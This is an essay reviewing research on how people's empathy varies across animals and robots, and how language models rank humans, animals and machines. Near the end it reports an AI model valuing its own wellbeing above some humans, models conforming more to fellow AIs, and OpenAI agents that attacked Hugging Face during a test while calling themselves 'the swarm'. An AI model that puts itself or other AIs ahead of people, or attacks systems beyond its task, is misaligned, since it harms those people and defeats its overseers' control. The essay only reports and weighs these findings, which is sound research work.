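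People's belief in a robot's mind can also increase. In another of the experiments, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't, then wrote down why the argument was probably right. Those who heard the case for robot minds were more comfortable with a robot shop assistant (5.1 out of 10, compared with 3.9) and more interested in having a robot as a companion (3.5, compared with 1.9). The experiment didn't include a human employee for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the penalty this would remove.

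### Where robots would fall among the animals

In the 2007 survey, people attributed less feeling to a robot than to a frog. The survey included no insects, so it doesn't show whether people would rate a robot above or below a housefly. In the 2023 survey, people gave even sentient AIs lower moral standing than animals. But people who read the word "animals" probably think of dogs and elephants before ticks, so a well-liked robot could still rank above the least popular species.

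The photograph survey measured empathy for 52 species, but no robot has been scored the same way. Other experiments measured anger at a man kicking a robot, the brain's response to a cut finger, comfort in a pharmacy and choices between two AIs. Those results can't be converted to the survey's scale, and none of the experiments included an animal. Moral concern for a perfectly humanlike robot was 51 out of 100, but there is no human or animal figure to compare it with.

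A rough order seems reasonable, though no single study confirms it. People probably feel about as little empathy for a plain machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, as for the lowest-ranked species in the photograph survey. A robot with a humanlike body that seems to suffer can arouse more sympathy, perhaps more than a fish or an insect does. There is no good evidence that people feel as much empathy for any existing robot as for a dog.

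## What the animal findings predict about care between humans and robots

Robots have no evolutionary lineage that split from ours, so researchers can't use a divergence time to read a robot's score off the curve from the photograph survey. Making up a very large divergence time doesn't help. To place robots among the animals, researchers have to compare the two directly.

### Why the curve doesn't reach robots

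Suppose someone gives a robot a distance of 4,000 million years, roughly the age of life on Earth, because it must be further from us than any plant. The empathy curve that Miralles and colleagues fitted subtracts 0.0012 for every million years of divergence time, *t*, and adds back 0.00000053 × *t*². It stops falling at

*t* = 0.0012 / (2 × 0.00000053) ≈ 1,132 million years

By that point the score has dropped by 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve then turns upward, regaining 0.07 by 1,496 million years, the distance of plants. At about 2,264 million years the score is back at its starting value, so the formula predicts as much empathy for an organism that distant as for one at no distance. At 4,000 million years the formula subtracts 4.8 and adds 8.48, which gives a score above 3.6, although the highest possible score is 1, for a species that wins all of its comparisons.

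The upturn is an artefact of the formula. The bent line that Miralles and colleagues also fitted would put the robot at about the level of jellyfish and plants, while the straight line that Dollion and colleagues fitted to children's scores would put it far below zero. These lines describe the species that people rated and provide no evidence about robots.

A deeper problem is that a robot's looks are not tied to its origins the way an animal's are. Close relatives of humans tend to look and behave like us, but the same factory could make one robot with a face and another without. People can also shape a robot to their taste much more completely than they have shaped dogs.

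### Three ways to extend the finding

Robots might fall on the plateau with the mushroom and the sea anemone, because they are as foreign to us as anything can be. Their design would then make little difference, and people would feel as little empathy for a humanoid as for a robot vacuum cleaner.

Alternatively, if a trait only has to look human to raise empathy, people might respond to a robot's humanlike features just as they respond to an animal's. A robot with a moving face and a voice could then draw more empathy than a scallop or even a fish, and a perfect replica of a person would draw as much as a person.

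A third possibility is that robots receive less empathy because they fall outside some category, whatever they look like. If the lowest empathy scores reflect only the recognition that something is alive, as Miralles and colleagues suggest, a robot should score below even the mushroom once people know it is a robot. The category could instead be humans, in which case a perfect replica of a person would score below a real one but might still score above every animal.

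The robot experiments count against a plateau for all robots. Viewers were angrier on behalf of a two-legged robot than a six-legged one, and people thought it more wrong to harm an AI with a humanlike body or one that expressed emotions. Likeness alone doesn't explain the results either, because the label "robot" lowered people's ratings of a photograph of a person. The best fit is a combination:

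concern for a robot = *a* × its likeness to humans − *c* (if people know it is a machine)

The deduction, *c*, varies with what people are rating. It was much larger for ratings of inner life than for ratings of comfort, and some people made almost no deduction when they rated service. Nobody has established whether people make the deduction because a robot isn't alive or because it isn't human. To find out, researchers could describe an alien and a robot with the same appearance and abilities, and compare people's concern for them.

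Newer ratings suggest that people place most machines near the bottom. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) reports how much mind 500 people attributed to various things on a scale from 0 to 10. Animals averaged 6.25, chatbots 2.57, natural things other than animals 2.36, and technology 1.86. Chatbots scored above other technology, as we would expect if humanlike behaviour matters, but they were much closer to it than to animals. The ratings don't show whether machines fall below living things that people think are mindless, because the natural category also includes nonliving things. They also measure belief in minds rather than empathy.

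A direct test would add robots to the photograph survey. Robots would belong on the plateau if a robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid both scored about 0.12, but if the humanoid scored far higher, likeness to humans would matter. Showing an android indistinguishable from a person, with and without a label identifying it as a robot, would measure how much that knowledge lowers the score. The compassion question would need rewriting because it asks whose life to spare, and an engineer may be able to restore a wrecked robot from a copy.

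### What animals suggest about conscious machines

In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) use people's views of animal consciousness to anticipate how society will respond to the idea of conscious AI. They point to psychological, social and economic factors.

The animal studies suggest that people attribute more mind to animals that resemble us, seem to learn from society to put humans far ahead of animals, and play down the minds of animals they eat. The experiment with robots in radioactive mines suggests that people may likewise doubt that machines have minds when they depend on the machines' work.

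However, economic interests could either strengthen or weaken the belief that machines have feelings. A farmer gains nothing if customers think pigs have rich inner lives, but a company selling companion robots might gain a lot if customers believe the robots love them. A company that uses machines for dangerous work benefits if people believe the machines feel nothing.

Companies can also change the evidence people use to judge whether a machine has feelings. A farmer can't stop a pig from squealing, but a developer can train a chatbot to deny that it has feelings or to talk about them constantly. Kim and colleagues found that safety training makes language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, attribute less mind to themselves. What a chatbot says about its feelings is therefore poor evidence of whether it has any, even though people treat expressed emotion as a reason for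 concern.

### Turning the gradient around

Humans care less about beings that are unlike them. People who conclude from this that robots will care little about us, because robots are unlike humans, are assuming that a robot's concern would also depend on how much others resemble the robot.

The empathy gradient describes how human observers respond to animals, and Miralles and colleagues trace it to abilities that evolved for human cooperation. A robot hasn't inherited those abilities, so we can't infer from the gradient how it would respond to humans, even though evolutionary distance is the same in both directions. The gradient doesn't even hold for all humans, since autistic adults felt better able to understand foxes than people.

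Even if a robot would care more about beings like itself, we couldn't predict how much it would care about us, because likeness can be measured in several ways. A humanoid robot has a body more like a person's than like a delivery drone's. A language model has no body, but it has learned from human writing and produces sentences as people do. By that measure, it is more like a human than like most machines.

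### The case from vulnerable bodies

The best argument for the premise starts from the idea that understanding someone's pain depends on having a body that can be hurt. Vanutelli and Balconi review theories in which an observer recognises an emotion by connecting what she sees with bodily states she has experienced. A machine that has never been in danger lacks the kind of experience that someone who has burned her hand can draw on when she sees another person touch a hot stove.

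Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose building robots that have to keep themselves in working order, the way a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar. Soft materials with many sensors would let a robot detect damage. They suggest that a robot monitoring its own condition this way might have something equivalent to feelings.

Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They argue that engineers have concentrated on making machines recognise feelings and display suitable responses, and have neglected making them feel. They warn that such a machine could behave like a sociopath, knowing what hurts people but having no feeling to restrain it. They propose making machines vulnerable too.

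If these accounts are right, a robot with no vulnerable body can't share the feelings of humans or of other robots. It would therefore be indifferent to everyone, rather than empathising most with those most like it, as humans do.

A vulnerable robot might be more likely to show such a gradient. If its worst problems were a flat battery and an overheated motor, it might respond more readily to other machines with the same problems than to a person with a migraine. Christov-Moore and colleagues want vulnerability to protect people, but unless the robot's vulnerabilities resembled ours, they could produce the bias that the reversed argument assumes.

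Helping someone doesn't always require sharing their feeling at the time, either. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) describes an anaesthetist who recognises that a patient is afraid of an injection and calms him without being afraid herself. She may care because she has been frightened before, though, so the example doesn't show that a machine could care without ever feeling anything.

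### The case from design and training

The main objection to the premise is that a machine's behaviour towards others depends on what its makers build and train it to do. Engineers could make a robot that protects humans and ignores other robots, or the reverse, without changing its body. Humans evolved a bias towards humanlike signals, but engineers don't have to copy it.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to train a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to be more compassionate towards animals. They trained one version on about 3,000 documents they had generated, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for other beings as a normal part of an AI assistant's competence. For comparison, they trained another version on questions about animals with compassionate answers. They gave both versions 26 questions about situations involving animals,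 and another language model marked the answers. The version trained on documents scored 77 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the other.

Such training doesn't make a language model more like a chicken, so likeness can't explain the change. The model trained on documents also gave more compassionate answers about humans, though the documents were about animals. The comparison between the two methods is less fair than it looks, because the documents contained about 5.1 million words and word fragments, while the model learned from only about 0.2 million in the question-and-answer version.

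The advantage of the documents also disappeared after Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the model on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals. Designers may therefore determine a machine's concern without having lasting control over it. A company could train a robot to be considerate and then partly undo that training by teaching it an unrelated task, such as folding laundry.

### Dogs and human distress

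Dogs are a useful test of whether concern for humans requires close kinship. They are much more distantly related to us than chimpanzees are and look less like us, yet several experiments suggest that they respond to human distress.

Dollion and colleagues describe two of these experiments. Huber and colleagues (2017) played sounds to dogs, which showed more signs of arousal and negative emotion after hearing a person cry. Katayama and colleagues (2019) put owners through a stressful social test and measured variation in the heartbeats of owners and dogs. When an owner's measurements changed more, the dog's tended to as well.

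These results are evidence of emotional contagion, in which one individual's state spreads to another. They don't show that the dogs understood what was wrong or wanted to help. A dog could dislike the sound of crying the way it dislikes a smoke alarm, or it could be reacting to a change in how a stressed owner holds the lead or smells.

Sanford, Burt and Meyers-Manor (2018) tested helping more directly. Owners sat behind a door that their dogs could push open, and either cried or hummed. Dogs were no more likely to open the door when the owner was crying, but those that opened it did so faster. Newen and colleagues take the speed as a sign that dogs can control their own distress well enough to help. But an upset dog may just want to be near its owner. Researchers have the same dispute about rats that free trapped companions, because the rats may be seeking company.

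The dog experiments show that a distant relative of humans can be responsive to us. None of them tested chimpanzees, so they don't show that dogs care about humans more than chimpanzees do. Newen and colleagues judge other great apes to be very similar to humans in their empathic abilities, and cite evidence that apes help others.

Selection by humans probably explains part of this. For thousands of years, people had good reason to keep and breed dogs that paid attention to them and get rid of those that didn't. This could have made dogs more sensitive to human voices and moods without making them more closely related to us. But pet dogs also live with people and depend on them for food, so they may learn what crying means. Comparing dogs with wolves that people had raised in the same way would help separate the effects of breeding from those of experience. Newen and colleagues' comparison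 can't do this because it puts dogs and wolves in a single group.

Their wider comparison also counts against kinship as the main influence on empathy. They rated several kinds of animal on five abilities, including registering another's emotions, taking another's perspective and coordinating with others. Dogs and wolves had a profile similar to that of ravens, crows and jays, although the ancestors of mammals and birds separated very early. Newen and colleagues attribute the similarity to convergent evolution in social species. Rats are slightly more closely related to us than dogs are, but had a much less developed profile. They scored low partly because research is missing, since an ability got a zero when there was no convincing evidence of it. Most of the evidence also concerns how animals treat their own species, not humans.

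Training and product testing could shape robots somewhat as breeding shaped dogs. If companies keep the versions that respond well to people, robots may become very responsive to humans despite having nothing like a human body. But selection can also reward the appearance of care. Shelter dogs that raised their eyebrows more were adopted sooner, whatever they felt, and a robot that sounds concerned may please customers as much as one that acts on their needs.

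The comparison is also limited because early dogs were already social mammals that could feel pain and form bonds, and breeders built on those traits. Dogs are evidence against the claim that care requires close likeness, but not against the claim that it requires a vulnerable body, because they have one.

### How language models rank humans and animals

Nobody can yet observe how a robot with concerns of its own would treat different species, but researchers can test language models, some of which engineers already use to control robots. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from earlier studies of people, including the sinking boats. The models nearly always chose to save one human, even over 100 dogs or 100 pigs, which was a stronger preference for humans than American adults showed.

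The models answered differently when a human and a chimpanzee had the same disease and there was only enough medicine for one. If the two had equal mental abilities, every model answered that saving either was equally right, whereas people favoured the human. If the chimpanzee had greater abilities, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models put humans first because they assume humans have more advanced minds. They also warn that mentioning mental ability may have made the models give it more weight, and that the models' training text probably included these questions.

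A language model might rank humans above dogs because it has absorbed human opinions or because it favours beings that use language as it does, so this ranking doesn't show whether the model is biased towards beings like itself. Comparisons between animals are more informative. A pig is as similar to a language model as a dog is, so similarity wouldn't explain a preference for dogs over pigs.

In those comparisons, the models' answers followed Western custom. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue statements about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, the models went along with them 59 per cent of the time on average. For cats, dogs and dolphins, they refused 95 per cent of the time. In a larger test, 17 models condemned 49 per cent of statements about using animals for fur but only 28 per cent of those about using them for meat. Human writing explains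 this difference between fur and meat, which nothing about a computer program itself would explain.

*Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) had already described how this could happen. Language models learn which words tend to occur together, so they pick up people's euphemisms for killing animals and the habit of writing about some animals as if they had no minds. Jotautaitė and colleagues think training models to suit human preferences may add to the effect, but they call their explanation of the causes speculative. They tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, which companies have since replaced.

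### Where models place themselves

To test whether a model favours things like itself, researchers have to ask it about machines as well as humans and animals. Kim and colleagues did this with three small models, asking them to rate how much of a mind each has on a scale from 0 to 10. They repeated the questions after altering the models internally, once to remove the effect of safety training and once to push the models towards claiming consciousness.

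| What was rated | People | Models as released | Safety training removed | Pushed towards claiming consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | not reported | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| The model itself | not applicable | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Other technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |

As released, the models attributed far more mind to humans and animals than to themselves. Safety training explains some of that, since their ratings of themselves more than doubled without it, but they still rated themselves below animals. The ratings in the last column are all close to 7, so they are hard to interpret; the altered models may have rated everything highly. Attributing a mind to something is also different from caring about it.

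*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides the clearest evidence on the other side. It used a model's choices between outcomes to estimate how much of one thing the model would trade for another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued its own wellbeing above that of many humans, including the average middle-class American, and valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. But by the same method, models also valued people from some countries more than others. A machine isn't more like the people of one country than another, so at least some of these preferences must come from something other than similarity.

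A model that copies human attitudes could learn that humans come first, or it could learn that everyone puts their own kind first and then count other AIs as its kind. The second lesson would produce the bias that the reversed argument predicts, but the bias would come from human writing and not from having an unfamiliar body.

A study of group pressure shows signs of the second lesson. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the participants had no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 17.4 per cent when the models read that they and the others were all AI assistants, and to 16.4 per cent when the researchers assigned everyone to an arbitrary "Group Blue".

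The colour label didn't make the others any more like the models, which suggests that the models were responding to being told they belonged to a group. People show the same tendency more strongly. The models also didn't significantly discount human majorities, although they strongly resisted a majority from "Group Green". Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. These results concern whose answers a model follows, and a model could trust other AIs on a maths question without caring what happens to them.

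Group identity can also appear without researchers assigning it. Soffer and colleagues point to OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 when they were supposed to be taking a test. The agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressured one another to conform. That is a reason to study how such groups treat outsiders, but a shared name doesn't show that the agents valued one another more than they valued humans.

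The models' rankings of animals mostly repeat human judgements, and the evidence that models favour their own kind is weak and mixed. Almost all of this evidence consists of written answers to hypothetical questions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier such tests don't show whether a model's stated concern for animals affects what it does when it has tools. Likewise, a robot's statement that it would save the human doesn't show whether it would.
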